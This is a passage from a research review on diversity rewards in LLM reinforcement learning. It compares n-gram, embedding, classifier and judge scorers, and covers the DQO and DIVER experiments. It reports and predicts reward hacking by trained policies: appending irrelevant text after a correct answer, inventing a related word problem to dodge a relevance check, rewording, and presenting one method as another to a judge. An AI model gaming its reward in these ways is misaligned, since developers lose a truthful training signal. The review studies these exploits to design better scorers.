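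El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the scorer's error is independent of the goal, and the tail of the error distribution alone then no longer determines the outcome. They construct a case with heavy-tailed errors in which the goal falls to its minimum, and falls faster when the tail is lighter. They also describe a benign case, where the correlation between score and goal vanishes among the top answers while the goal keeps rising. A weak correlation late in training therefore does not prove that the policy has gamed the scorer.

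The heavy-tail theorem doesn't directly describe these diversity scores because they are bounded. Cosine distance can't exceed 2, and the classifier share and the judge's $1/n$ can't exceed 1. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart. For a bounded score, *Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses "heavy tail" to mean that many answers lie near the maximum. This clustering is the more relevant danger for a judge, because an answer that exploits the judge gets the same top score as a real discovery.

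Kwa and colleagues also tested two ordinary reward models and found mostly light tails. They suggest that reward models fail anyway because error and true value are dependent. The three-output example fits this explanation, since its rewards are bounded and its exploit is a bad answer with a large error. A KL penalty may not help much in such cases either. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, the penalty acted like early stopping and didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, although they warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

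### Which part of the score is cheaper to raise

How much training reinforces a behavior depends on how often it appears as well as how highly it scores. Suppose one rollout in ten contains padding and one in 200 uses a new method correctly. A group of eight rollouts then has a 57% chance of including padding and a 4% chance of including a correct use of the new method. Even if the scorer gives the new method twice the bonus, padding receives ten times as much in total. The feedback loop that narrows a model's solutions would then widen the gap.

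In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present DIVER, a method that adds a bonus for n-gram or equation diversity to the correctness reward. They observe that the bonus is much easier to earn than a correct answer, especially on hard problems. If wrong answers also earned the bonus, it would be the only difference in reward when all eight rollouts were wrong, and the policy would learn to be wrong in varied ways. DIVER therefore limits the bonus to correct answers, but the policy can still use any exploit that keeps the answer correct.

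The argument fits any outcome unless we can use it to predict which exploit comes next. With an n-gram formula, the easiest ways to raise the score are rewording and, as in Darling's 4-gram run, appending new text.

Embedding distance should reward synonyms less than n-gram measures do, so the easiest exploit is probably to append material or drift to another topic. A classifier is vulnerable wherever its labels are loosely defined. An LLM judge can flag a paragraph about sailing as irrelevant, but it may accept a familiar method presented as another one. For example, a model could write that it will solve a quadratic equation by completing the square, then apply the quadratic formula. Under the $1/n$ rule, if all eight rollouts in a group use the same method, one that the judge mistakes for a different method gets a bonus of 1 instead of 1/8.

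| Scorer | Predicted cheapest move | What training should show |
|---|---|---|
| N-gram formula | Reword, or append new text | More unique word sequences with the same content |
| Embedding distance | Append material or drift off topic | Longer or less relevant answers with the same method |
| Equivalence classifier | Vary details that the labels count as differences | Rearranged steps within one method |
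| LLM judge | Present the same method as another | More approaches according to the judge used for the reward than according to a different judge |

Curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching observations it predicts badly, had an earlier version of this problem. In the usual example, an agent in a maze finds a television showing random noise. The next image is always unpredictable, so the agent can keep collecting the bonus by staying in front of the screen instead of exploring. More practice at prediction doesn't remove the exploit, because there is nothing in the noise to learn. Random text poses a similar problem for a diversity reward, since it always differs from every other answer.

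### When moving the exploit is progress

The best reply is that the policy will learn the easiest way to raise its score, but the scorer affects which way is easiest. If a scorer makes rewording, padding and disguise all harder than producing a new idea, the easiest way left is to produce outputs that really differ. Even if a scorer doesn't achieve this, making an exploit harder to find may give real variety time to grow first.

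Economists and computer scientists study the same problem in how people respond to tests. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) describes when a scoring rule can lead people to put effort into real improvement instead of gaming. It finds that if any reasonable rule can do this, a simple linear rule can too.

*Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) simulates an agent that has to pass a series of thresholds. No set of thresholds produced any improvement while gaming cost less than 0.28 times as much as honest effort. Just above that cost, improvement began. The exact number belongs to that model, but it shows that gaming doesn't have to become more expensive than honest work before a scoring rule starts to help. It also suggests that a scorer could get steadily better for some time with nothing to show for it. (These models assume an agent that weighs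 costs and plans ahead, whereas a policy only becomes more likely to repeat what earned a reward.)

Some direct evidence suggests that a better scorer does more than move the exploit. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that larger reward models led to better gold scores, and Darling's accuracy gains in mathematics also support this view. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their trends may not hold for models that can.

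The difficulty of producing real variety also depends on the task. For a prompt that asks for a shop or an animal, naming another one takes a few words, so real variety may already be the easiest way to raise the score under any scorer that recognizes it. A second method in mathematics is harder to produce because it has to work. Lee and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to look for several approaches improved accuracy mainly on problems where it could carry out the alternatives. If a small model can carry out only one method, any bonus it earns for a new approach has to come from the scorer's error.

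## What embedding distance responds to besides meaning

A policy that has learned only one method can still raise its embedding diversity score if something other than the method changes the embedding. Researchers can test what changes embeddings by using fixed text, before any training. Many assume that embedding distance reflects meaning. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which compares language models on marketing tasks, embeds ten answers to each prompt, averages the cosine distances between them and treats a higher average as a broader set of ideas. Its stated reason is that embeddings capture "semantic differences beyond surface-level wording".

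Embedding distance can misjudge differences in content in two ways. An embedding model can place two answers with the same content far apart, which rewards the policy for mere rewording, or place two answers with different content close together, which leaves a real difference unrewarded. Under GRPO these errors add up, because an inflated score for rewording raises the group average that the underrewarded answer is compared with.

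A simplified model shows how both can happen at once. Suppose the embedding of a correct solution has length 1 and consists of three perpendicular parts: the set-up that every solution to the problem shares, the method, and the wording. Let $\alpha$ and $\omega$ be the squared lengths of the method and wording parts. If the method parts of two solutions are either identical or perpendicular, and likewise the wording parts, the distance between the solutions is

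$$1-\cos(e_i,e_j)=\alpha\,[\text{methods differ}]+\omega\,[\text{wordings differ}]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. With $\alpha=0.04$ and $\omega=0.06$, the shared set-up takes up the other 0.90, a paraphrase scores 0.06, and a new method in the old wording scores 0.04. Real embeddings don't divide this neatly, but the thing to measure is the same: how much wording counts compared with method.

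### Asking people which solutions match

Lee and colleagues measured this for mathematics, starting with human labels. They took 20 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and chose four pairs of correct solutions to each. All the pairs for a given problem came from the same language model. They judged that the two solutions used the same approach in two of the pairs and different approaches in the other two. They then collected two independent labels for each of the 80 pairs from 17 annotators, who all had at least a bachelor's degree in an engineering-related field.

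The annotators agreed on 80% of the pairs, and the researchers settled the other 16 themselves. Two people guessing on a balanced set like this one would agree about half the time, so the 67% agreement in geometry and in counting problems is only about a third of the way from guessing to full agreement. When annotators disagree this often, no scorer can match their judgments closely.

Lee and colleagues tested cosine distance and bigram distance against these labels. Bigram distance is one minus the fraction of adjacent word pairs in either solution that appear in both. Both distances produced both kinds of error.

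### Rewording can count for more than a new method

To isolate the effect of wording, Lee and colleagues generated paraphrases that kept each solution's approach. The light rewrites changed only local wording or notation, such as $y=mx+b$ to $mx-y+b=0$. The heavier ones also changed the presentation, for example from compact to verbose. Light rewrites alone pushed same-approach pairs further apart than the original different-approach pairs, and the heavier rewrites added little.

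The test reworded only the same-approach pairs, so it doesn't show that wording affects embedding distance more than method does when both vary freely. But it is close to the choice a policy faces, which is whether to change the wording or the method of its usual solution. Changing the wording is easier and may well get a higher reward. The quadratic example, where the factoring answer was further from the original than the paraphrase was, now seems to overstate how well embeddings distinguish a new method from new wording.

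This seems to contradict Ba and colleagues, whose embedding scores nearly always fell when they replaced a second solution with paraphrases of the first. The most likely explanation is that their two solutions came from different models. Those solutions probably differed in phrasing habits as well as in reasoning, and the paraphrases removed some of both differences. In Lee and colleagues' data, a single model wrote both solutions in a pair, so most of the distance had to come from the method. Training is more like Lee and colleagues' setup, because one policy writes every rollout.

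Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) had similar trouble with opinions instead of proofs. In *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, they trained models to consider contested questions from several people's points of view. They first tried scoring diversity by splitting each output into separate opinions, embedding each one and averaging the comparisons between all pairs. They dropped this score because it was sensitive to word choice and didn't fully capture how the opinions differed. They give no figures for this, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled test. Their printed formula also averages cosine similarity, not distance, so taken literally it would reward opinions for agreeing, though this may just be a slip in the notation.

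Their replacement averages eight scores for features such as vocabulary, sentence length and the use of function words, so it is no closer to measuring meaning. Three doctoral students rated the diversity of 240 outputs, and the new score's alignment with their ratings ranged from 0.88 to 0.95, depending on the model. People who give a general diversity rating may therefore be responding partly to surface variation, which is a reason to prefer labels from raters who were asked specifically about content or approach.

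### Shared set-up hides a change of method

One problem in Lee and colleagues' collection is to find the length of an angle bisector in a triangle with sides 9, 12 and 15. Six correct solutions from one model all use the angle bisector theorem to find that the bisector cuts the side of length 9 into pieces of 5 and 4. They differ only in the last step, where four use a formula for the bisector's length, one uses Stewart's theorem and one uses the law of cosines. An embedding of each whole solution mostly encodes what the six have in common.

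To see how common this is, the researchers took each word in a solution and calculated the share of the problem's correct solutions that contain it, then averaged over words and solutions. The median across problems was 61.2%. This somewhat overstates the shared set-up, because it includes words like "the" that appear in almost any solution. Still, both distances were much worse at separating same-approach from different-approach pairs in the half of the problems with above-median overlap. Each half has only about ten problems, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

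Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, would not make differences in method stand out more from differences in wording, because it enlarges both by the same factor.

### Telling two approaches from three

Lee and colleagues ran a larger test of whether diversity scores can rank whole sets of solutions. They began with 469 MATH problems for which a small model could carry out at least three distinct approaches. Three base models wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and GPT-5.2 sorted the correct ones by approach. The researchers then repeatedly drew two sets of four solutions, one covering exactly one more approach than the other, and counted how often a score ranked the more varied set higher.

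The test covered five scores: bigram distance, self-BLEU, cosine distance, the share of distinct equations, and RPD, which compares embeddings of individual reasoning steps. All five did well at distinguishing one approach from two, but were much weaker at distinguishing two from three, or three from four.

Part of this drop comes from averaging, because the average distance among four solutions depends on how many of their six pairs differ in approach. The table uses the distances from the quadratic example, 0.06 for a pair with the same approach and 0.12 for a pair with different approaches.

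| Comparison | How the four solutions divide | Pairs that differ in approach | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approach or two | 4, or 2+2 | 0, or 4 | 0.06, or 0.10 |
| Two approaches or three | 2+2, or 2+1+1 | 4, or 5 | 0.10, or 0.11 |
| Three approaches or four | 2+1+1, or 1+1+1+1 | 5, or 6 | 0.11, or 0.12 |

The second approach raises the average distance by 0.04, while the third and fourth raise it by only 0.01 each, so differences in wording can hide the smaller increases much more easily. The drop therefore doesn't prove that embeddings are worse at recognizing a third approach than a second. It is still a problem for the reward, because average distance rises only a quarter as much for the third approach as for the second, while a count of approaches rises by one each time.

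Another of their tests avoids this arithmetic by comparing single pairs. It measures how often two solutions that take different approaches are further apart than two that take the same approach. Cosine distance did worst on the solutions of all three models, and bigram distance did best on two of the three. RPD, which uses a language model to break each solution into steps before embedding them, did no better than bigram distance. So a large modern embedding model was worse than a count of shared word pairs at distinguishing approaches to the same mathematics problem, though results varied a lot from problem to problem.

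Changing the embedding model didn't help much. The main tests used Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Lee and colleagues also tried two other general-purpose models, one of them OpenAI's, and two designed for code, and all four showed the same weakness when there were more than two approaches. The weakness also appeared in scores on OlympiadBench problems. Word pairs tracked the approach better than runs of three or four words, so the 4-gram share that lost to Darling's classifier may not be the best n-gram formula.

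Embeddings clearly beat n-grams on the short replies and story endings that Tevet and Berant collected. When a story ending has new content, it usually has new subject matter too, which an embedding captures well. In mathematics, the problem fixes the subject matter, so a new method may show up mainly in a few specific phrases, such as the name of a theorem. A bigram count captures those phrases, while a single vector for the whole solution may blur them. This explanation is a guess. Bigram distance's better ranking of ordinary solutions doesn't make it a safer reward, because the light rewrites inflated it too.

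### Checking the judge against people

The ranking tests depend on the accuracy of GPT-5.2's sorting. Lee and colleagues checked the sorting on the 80 labelled pairs. GPT-5.2 agreed with the human reference on 85% of them, slightly more often than the annotators agreed with each other. It differed from the reference on only two of the 64 pairs that both annotators had labelled the same way.

These figures imply that the judge matched the reference on only six of the 16 disputed pairs. Sixteen pairs are too few to show that it does worse than guessing, but its reliability clearly comes from the easy ones. Claude Sonnet 5 also agreed with the reference 85% of the time, but its agreement was spread more evenly, at about 57 of the 64 clear pairs and 11 of the 16 disputed ones. The researchers repeated the judge-dependent steps using Claude as the judge and reached the same conclusions.

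The wording of the prompt affected how the judge grouped solutions. In early trials the judge separated solutions too readily, for instance because of notation or an extra verification step. The final prompt lists such differences as irrelevant and tells the judge to merge groups when in doubt. The researchers developed the prompt on separate problems, so the 80 pairs remained a fair test.

The human labels cover only pairs of solutions, but the ranking tests required the judge to sort up to 32 at once. The judge sorted them in batches of at most eight, then compared one representative from each resulting group, so a mistake about a representative would misplace its whole group. Random mistakes would push every score towards 50%, so they wouldn't explain why cosine distance did worse than bigram distance. A judge that gives weight to shared phrases could explain it.

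### The formula matters as well as the embedding

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann et al., 2026) compares 21 ways of turning a set of embeddings into one diversity score. Its benchmark, EmbDivBench, contains series of 10,000-item collections that differ in one respect at a time: the number of categories (variety), how evenly the items are spread across them (balance), or how far apart the categories are (disparity). Each series has five levels. A good score should put the levels in the right order, which the benchmark measures with a rank correlation, where 1 means perfect order and 0 means no relationship.

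Mean pairwise distance, the most widely used score, did well on simulated vectors. Its average correlation was only about half as high on Wikipedia sentences, with topics as the categories and MiniLM, a small embedding model. On the same sentences, the average distance to the nearest neighbour reached a correlation of 0.82. Graph Entropy, which is based on the entropy of each item's distances to the others, had the highest correlation, at 0.88. Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance at all, which supports MoDA's choice of the nearest neighbour over the group average.

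The design of the variety series partly explains the trouble with the mean. The number of topics grows from 10 to 50, but the topics always belong to the same ten broad domains, so about 90% of pairs come from different domains at every level. Adding topics changes only the remaining 10% of pairs, most of which go from sharing a topic to sharing only a domain. A nearest-neighbour score depends on these close pairs. Similarly, if a policy found a new variant of a familiar idea, the group's mean distance would hardly change.

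The log-determinant, which resembles the group scores that some training methods use, fell from a perfect 1.00 on simulated disparity to 0.24 on Wikipedia sentences. This drop is probably weak evidence about training. With 10,000 embeddings of 384 numbers each, the determinant would be zero without a small correction term, so the score depends partly on that term, a problem that a group of eight rollouts doesn't have.

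Some results changed with the embedding model. Mean pairwise distance was weak on both variety and balance with MiniLM and reasonable on both with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. With E5, which is about the same size as the Qwen3 model, it was strong on balance and weak on variety. Graph Entropy's correlation on disparity was 0.80 with MiniLM but 0.50 with Qwen3. Still, with all three models, scores based on graphs did best on average, scores based directly on distances did worst, and disparity was the hardest thing to measure. Ba and colleagues also found that the formula matters for story endings, where some scores captured human ratings of diversity better than others.

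EmbDivBench is better evidence about how diversity formulas compare than about whether they detect different ideas. Its items are single sentences, it uses Wikipedia topics as a stand-in for meaning, and 17.9% of the 750 sentences that one of the researchers checked didn't fit their topic. Its ranking of the formulas may not hold when a developer compares eight long answers to one prompt.

### Topic and style

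Embeddings respond strongly to a change of subject. *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that calculates 22 embedding-based diversity scores and tests it on collections of 1,000 short texts. The mean cosine distance was 0.812 for news alone, 0.917 for news mixed with scientific abstracts, and 0.952 when text from GitHub and YouTube was added. The sources differ in genre as well as subject, so the test doesn't separate the two effects. But if this distance were used as a reward, a policy could readily increase it by drifting off topic.

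Style seems to affect embedding distance less, at least for some models. The same researchers compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. A model trained to represent style gave a mean distance of 0.348 for the human essays and 0.089 for the machine-written ones, so the human essays varied far more in style. A general-purpose semantic model gave nearly the same mean distance for both, 0.825 for the human essays and 0.824 for the machine-written ones.

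That is good evidence that embedding distance measures more than wording. It is weaker evidence that the distance would work well as a reward, because these essays covered many topics, and topic differences probably account for most of a distance as large as 0.82. Rollouts for one prompt share a topic, so style can account for a larger share of the distance between them. Lee and colleagues' light rewrites changed little besides style, and they were enough to reverse the ordering.

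In the first study in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026), 200 people wrote short stories, half of them with access to an AI assistant. The researchers measured similarity with both seven embedding models and four scores based on words or characters. The AI's first full drafts were much more alike than the stories people submitted. For the submitted stories, the word and character scores showed almost no difference between those written with AI and those written alone, but the embedding scores still showed the AI-assisted stories to be more alike.

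So the embeddings detected a similarity that remained after people had changed the words. Jo and Raghavan attribute it to narrative structure and style, and say embeddings in general capture a mixture of meaning and style. They chose three of the seven models because those models capture style, or might. In a second study, 400 people wrote product pitches of 100 to 125 words, and both kinds of score still showed a difference at submission. Across the two studies, 19 of 28 embedding tests found the AI-assisted texts significantly more alike, so a researcher using only one embedding model could have reached either conclusion.

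### Length, language and small changes of content

Text length causes a separate problem. Most embedding models ignore anything past a maximum input length, so a policy gains nothing by padding beyond that point, but it also gets no credit for a new method that appears there. Su, Velayuthan and colleagues embed long texts in chunks and combine the vectors. In their test of mixed sources, they used only texts of 201 to 300 characters so that long texts wouldn't distort the scores. Jo and Raghavan left out drafts of under 200 words when they tracked stories through the writing session, because embeddings of such short texts might be unstable or biased.

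Combining vectors also shows why padding can pay. Suppose an answer and its padding get equal weight, the combined embedding is their average, and the cosine between the two is $c$. The padded answer's distance from the original is then

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

For an unrelated paragraph, with $c=0$, the distance is 0.29, close to the 0.30 assumed for the paragraph about sailing. For a loosely related one, with $c=0.5$, it is 0.13, slightly more than the 0.12 for factoring. Less relevant padding therefore gets a higher reward. Not every embedding model behaves like an average, so these numbers are a better guide to the direction of the incentive than to its size.

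None of these experiments measures the effect of changing only the language, a negation or a number. The effect of changing the language probably depends largely on how the embedding model was trained. A model trained to place translations close together should give a policy little reward for switching to Chinese, which gamed the 4-gram score, but a model trained only on English text offers no such protection.

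Negations and numbers are more likely to cause the opposite error, where texts with different meanings are scored as similar. "The function is increasing" and "the function is not increasing" share their topic and nearly all their words, so a score that depends mostly on topic and wording may rate them as near-copies. In mathematics, the correctness reward catches many such differences. But in a story, whether the heroine accepts or refuses an offer can change the whole plot, and a policy may earn more by describing the room differently than by changing her decision. Text can also be deliberately constructed so that its embedding changes a lot while its meaning stays the same.

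## What models do when rewarded for embedding distance

Tests on fixed text can identify errors a policy might exploit, but a training run is needed to see which ones it does exploit. In *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained small models on an embedding reward and described both the successes and the failures of training. They call their method Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO).

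### Volume instead of average distance

DQO scores a group as a whole. It turns each of the $k$ rollouts into an embedding of length 1 and puts the cosines between them into a $k \times k$ matrix $L$. The determinant of $L$ is the squared volume of the slanted box that has the embeddings as its edges. If two embeddings nearly coincide, the box is almost flat, however far away the others are. Apart from a KL penalty, the policy maximizes

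$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(y_i) + \alpha \log\det L$$

where $r(y_i)$ is the quality reward for rollout $i$ and $\alpha$ sets how much diversity counts.

With two answers whose embeddings have cosine $c$, the box is a parallelogram, and its squared area is

$$\det L = 1\cdot 1 - c\cdot c = 1-c^2$$

An exact copy has $c=1$, so the determinant is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Such values destabilized training, so Chen and colleagues add the identity matrix $I$, which changes the 1s on the diagonal to 2s and makes the two-answer determinant $4-c^2$. The table shows the results with and without $I$ for the cosines assumed earlier for the quadratic equation, with the original solution as one of the two answers.

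| Other answer | Cosine with the original | log det L | log det (L + I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1.00 | −∞ | 1.10 |
| Paraphrase | 0.94 | −2.15 | 1.14 |
| Factoring | 0.88 | −1.49 | 1.17 |
| Padded | 0.70 | −0.67 | 1.26 |
| Cosine of zero | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.39 |

The padded answer still scores higher than the factoring answer. With only two answers and no negative cosines, the determinant increases with their distance, so it ranks pairs in the same order as embedding distance, mistakes included. It can rank groups differently from average distance only when they contain three or more answers.

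DQO credits each rollout with the group's log-determinant minus the log-determinant without that rollout. This difference is always between 0 and $\log(1+k)$, which keeps the diversity term from dominating the update.

### Two cities or eleven

Chen and colleagues first tried DQO on one prompt that asked for a city to visit and a reason. They trained one policy on the quality reward alone, one with mean pairwise distance as the diversity score, and one with the determinant as the diversity score, then sampled 100 answers from each. The last column gives the effective number of cities, calculated from the city counts in the same way as the effective number of solutions.

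| Diversity score | Cities recommended in 100 answers | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| None | Tokyo 97, New York 3 | 1.1 |
| Mean pairwise distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 | 3.0 |
| Determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, seven others once each | 4.6 |

Rewarding mean distance stopped Tokyo from dominating the answers, but two cities made up 85 of the 100. Chen and colleagues expected this, because a group of answers can have a high mean distance if it forms two tight clusters that are far apart.

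For example, suppose two rollouts in a group of three name cities A and B, whose embeddings have cosine similarity 0. The third can repeat A or name a new city, C, whose embedding has cosine similarity 0.6 with both.

| Third answer | Mean pairwise distance | det (L + I) |
|---|---|---|
| A again | 0.67 | 6.00 |
| C | 0.60 | 6.56 |

Mean distance gives a higher reward for repeating A than for adding C, because a second A adds another full-length distance to B, while C lies fairly close to both cities. The determinant gives a higher reward for adding C. Nearest-neighbour distance, which MoDA uses, would also discourage the repeat, since two identical answers both score zero.

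Changing the formula therefore closed one exploit without improving the embedding. The fix was partial, since three cities still accounted for 86 of the 100 answers, and it was tested on only one prompt. In Chen and colleagues' larger experiments, changing the embedding model made little difference. On grade-school mathematics, policies trained with three different embedding models produced 39% to 42% distinct 4-grams and solved 90.4% to 91.2% of problems within ten attempts.

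Mean distance is still used. *Creative Priming* (2026) includes a baseline that multiplies each answer's mean cosine distance by a quality score. The baseline caps each distance at 1, which removes one version of the cluster problem. Without the cap, four answers split evenly between two opposite directions would have a mean distance of 1.33, higher than the 1.00 for four answers at right angles to each other. With the cap, the split group's mean distance is 0.67.

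### A correct answer followed by something else

The determinant does not prevent padding. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. When the quality reward checked only the final answer, the model learned to answer correctly and then add irrelevant text.

In one example, the policy has to work out how many coins Gretchen has in total if she has 70 gold coins, 30 more than she has silver coins. It works out that she has 40 silver coins and gives the correct total, 110. It then writes a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of five and starts to solve it. The correct total earns the quality reward, and the extra question moves the response's embedding away from those of the other rollouts.

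Chen and colleagues tried to block this by multiplying the diversity term by the cosine similarity between the prompt and the answer, so that material unrelated to the prompt would reduce the credit. But the policy got around this. When asked how many hours Bobby's lunches and breaks add up to over five days, it correctly answered 5, then made up and answered a second word problem about how many minutes Bobby has to walk his dog.

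The second problem shares a name and a format with the prompt, so it adds distance while reducing similarity only slightly. If it doubles the diversity term and reduces the similarity by a tenth, the product rises by 80%. The similarity check led to padding that looked more relevant but was no more useful.

Chen and colleagues report that the padding disappeared when they replaced the final-answer check with a reward model that scores the quality of the whole answer. They don't say how often padding occurred before or after the change. They also count the need for a reward model as a limitation, because an exact check of the final answer takes little compute and is widely used in mathematics. A reward model is also a learned scorer, with errors that a policy can exploit.

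This is what we would expect from embedding distance, given the argument about easy exploits. Li and colleagues saw nearly the same behavior with the 4-gram score, where the policy gave its answer and then added reflections on the problem. They described no such padding in their classifier run, although they too checked only the final answer. So the choice of scorer probably matters, but using a single vector for the whole text doesn't appear to improve enough on n-grams.

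### What DQO achieved with a reward model

With the reward model in place, DQO helped. On GSM8K it solved 91.2% of problems within ten attempts, compared with 87.9% for plain GRPO, while accuracy on a single attempt hardly changed (76.3% against 76.8%). Padding can't raise those figures. But a method that rewarded randomness in token choice, without using embeddings, reached 92.6% within ten attempts and 77.0% on one. That method did much worse than DQO on Dolly, a collection of general instructions, so DQO's advantage over it was consistency across tasks.

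It is harder to tell whether the answers contained more ideas. Most of the paper's diversity measures count shared words. The paper also uses GPT-4o-mini as a judge, but some of the reasons it gave for preferring DQO's answers on Dolly concern surface variation, such as formatting and added editorial commentary. In a small human study with 18 prompts, people's average preference for DQO on diversity was 0.66, where 0.5 would mean no difference, which suggests a modest real gain. The printed human and judge scores have a correlation of only about 0.4, although Chen and colleagues describe them as "highly correlated".

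### When diversity outweighs quality

A reward model protects the quality of answers only if quality has enough weight relative to diversity. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving the identity matrix a smaller weight, $\gamma$, so that the diversity term became $\log\det(L+\gamma I)$. With two answers, this term is higher when their cosine is 0 than when they are identical. The difference is $\log 4 - \log 3$, or 0.29, when $\gamma=1$, and $\log 1.21 - \log 0.21$, or 1.75, when $\gamma=0.1$. Cutting $\gamma$ to a tenth strengthens the incentive to make the answers differ about as much as multiplying $\alpha$ by six.

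In the table, quality on Dolly is the reward model's score and quality on GSM8K is the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | α | γ | Distinct 4-grams | Quality, one answer | Quality, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 6.56 | 8.74 |
| Dolly | 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 6.72 | 8.90 |
| Dolly | 1 | 0.1 | 0.96 | 3.44 | 6.38 |
| GSM8K | 1 | 1 | 0.42 | 76.3 | 91.2 |
| GSM8K | 1 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 77.5 | 92.0 |
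| GSM8K | 1 | 0.1 | 0.79 | 73.3 | 93.9 |
| GSM8K | 2 | 1 | 0.54 | 76.7 | 92.7 |
| GSM8K | 2 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 78.0 | 93.2 |
| GSM8K | 2 | 0.1 | 0.88 | 63.5 | 91.3 |

On these figures, halving $\gamma$ helped slightly. Reducing it to 0.1 nearly halved the quality of a single answer on Dolly, even though the reward model still scored the whole text. (Elsewhere the paper gives 5.92 instead of 6.56 for the standard Dolly setting, but the fall is large either way.) On GSM8K with $\alpha=1$, the same reduction made single attempts worse but sets of ten better. The diversity measures improved steadily as $\gamma$ fell, so a developer who looked only at them would miss the loss of quality.

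Another way to protect quality is to restrict which answers can earn diversity credit. In *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to rewrite worked solutions as training data for another model. A rewrite could earn diversity credit only if its final answer was correct and a language model accepted its reasoning. It earned the credit if it was, on average, further from the other rewrites that passed these checks than they were from one another.

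When Wang and colleagues rewarded invalid rewrites as well as valid ones, the share of rewrites that passed the check fell from 75.0% to 71.6%, and the second model's average mathematics score fell from 21.1 to 19.5. This change also affected a bonus for text that the original model would be likely to write, so the diversity reward may not account for the full declines. Removing the diversity reward lowered the mathematics score to 20.2. An embedding reward can evidently be useful when a check covers the reasoning as well as the answer.

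### Counting approaches after training

None of these results shows how many methods a policy uses. For that, Lee and colleagues use approach coverage, or Cov@16, the expected number of distinct approaches among 16 correct solutions. They take up to 64 samples per problem, keep the correct ones and have GPT-5.2 sort them by approach. If $M$ solutions are correct and approach $i$ accounts for $n_i$ of them, the estimate for the problem is

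$$\sum_i \left(1-\frac{\binom{M-n_i}{16}}{\binom{M}{16}}\right)$$

Each term is the chance that a random 16 of the $M$ solutions include that approach at least once. Suppose all 64 solutions are correct and three approaches account for 60, 3 and 1 of them. Their chances of appearing are 1.00, 0.58 and 0.25, so the coverage is 1.83. An even split would give almost exactly 3. Coverage therefore falls when an approach becomes rare, even if the policy still uses it occasionally.

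Lee and colleagues trained the base models Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B for 100 steps on problems from MATH. They compared plain GRPO with DQO and two versions of DIVER, Hu and colleagues' method, which adds a capped diversity bonus to correct answers. One version measures shared word sequences with BLEU, and the other measures the share of a solution's equations that no other rollout contains. They measured accuracy on OlympiadBench and coverage on 150 MATH problems that have several workable approaches.

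| Training | 3B pass@1 | 3B pass@32 | 3B Cov@16 | 7B pass@1 | 7B pass@32 | 7B Cov@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.19 | 60.30 | 2.302 | 19.10 | 66.52 | 1.956 |
| Plain GRPO | 27.81 | 64.44 | 1.786 | 37.08 | 71.70 | 1.761 |
| DQO | 26.48 | 63.85 | 1.853 | 31.86 | 66.20 | 1.508 |
| DIVER, BLEU | 28.22 | 65.93 | 1.519 | 38.36 | 72.19 | 1.524 |
| DIVER, equations | 29.31 | 66.67 | 1.884 | 39.42 | 71.11 | 1.573 |

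Every trained policy used fewer approaches than the model it started from. The embedding reward preserved clearly more coverage than the BLEU reward with the smaller model (1.853 against 1.519) but slightly less with the larger one (1.508 against 1.524), where all three diversity rewards preserved less coverage than plain GRPO.

Even the advantage on the smaller, 3-billion-parameter model looks doubtful after Lee and colleagues repeated parts of the comparison. They had Claude Sonnet 5 sort the same policies' solutions, retrained each policy with three random seeds, and trained some policies for 200 steps.

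| 3B training | GPT-5.2 as judge | Claude as judge | Three seeds, mean ± SD | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 2.13 | – | – |
| Plain GRPO | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.71 ± 0.09 | 1.45 |
| DQO | 1.85 | 1.77 | 1.69 ± 0.14 | 1.59 |
| DIVER, BLEU | 1.52 | 1.76 | 1.61 ± 0.09 | 1.45 |
| DIVER, equations | 1.88 | 1.71 | 1.75 ± 0.12 | – |

With Claude as the judge, the gap between DQO and the BLEU version shrinks from 0.33 to 0.01. Across three seeds, the gap is 0.08, smaller than the variation between runs. DQO keeps more coverage after 200 steps, but this may be because it learned less. Its pass@1 at that point is 25.9%, compared with 31.4% for plain GRPO. The evidence for a loss of approaches compared with the untrained model is much stronger, since the loss appears with both judges and all three seeds.

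The comparison doesn't isolate the scorer either, because DIVER gives its bonus only to correct answers, while DQO's diversity term covers the whole group, right or wrong. That could explain some of DQO's lower accuracy. A version of DIVER with embedding distance in place of BLEU would be a fairer test. The diversity measure also leaves out problems on which any of the 3-billion-parameter policies gave fewer than 16 correct solutions, so it covers only problems that the models could solve fairly often.

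Still, these results make it harder to claim that an embedding reward preserves different methods in mathematics. They also weaken pass@k as evidence of variety, including Li and colleagues' gain in pass@128. The BLEU version solved more problems within 32 attempts than plain GRPO at both model sizes, although GPT-5.2 found fewer approaches in the BLEU version's solutions.

### More variation inside one approach

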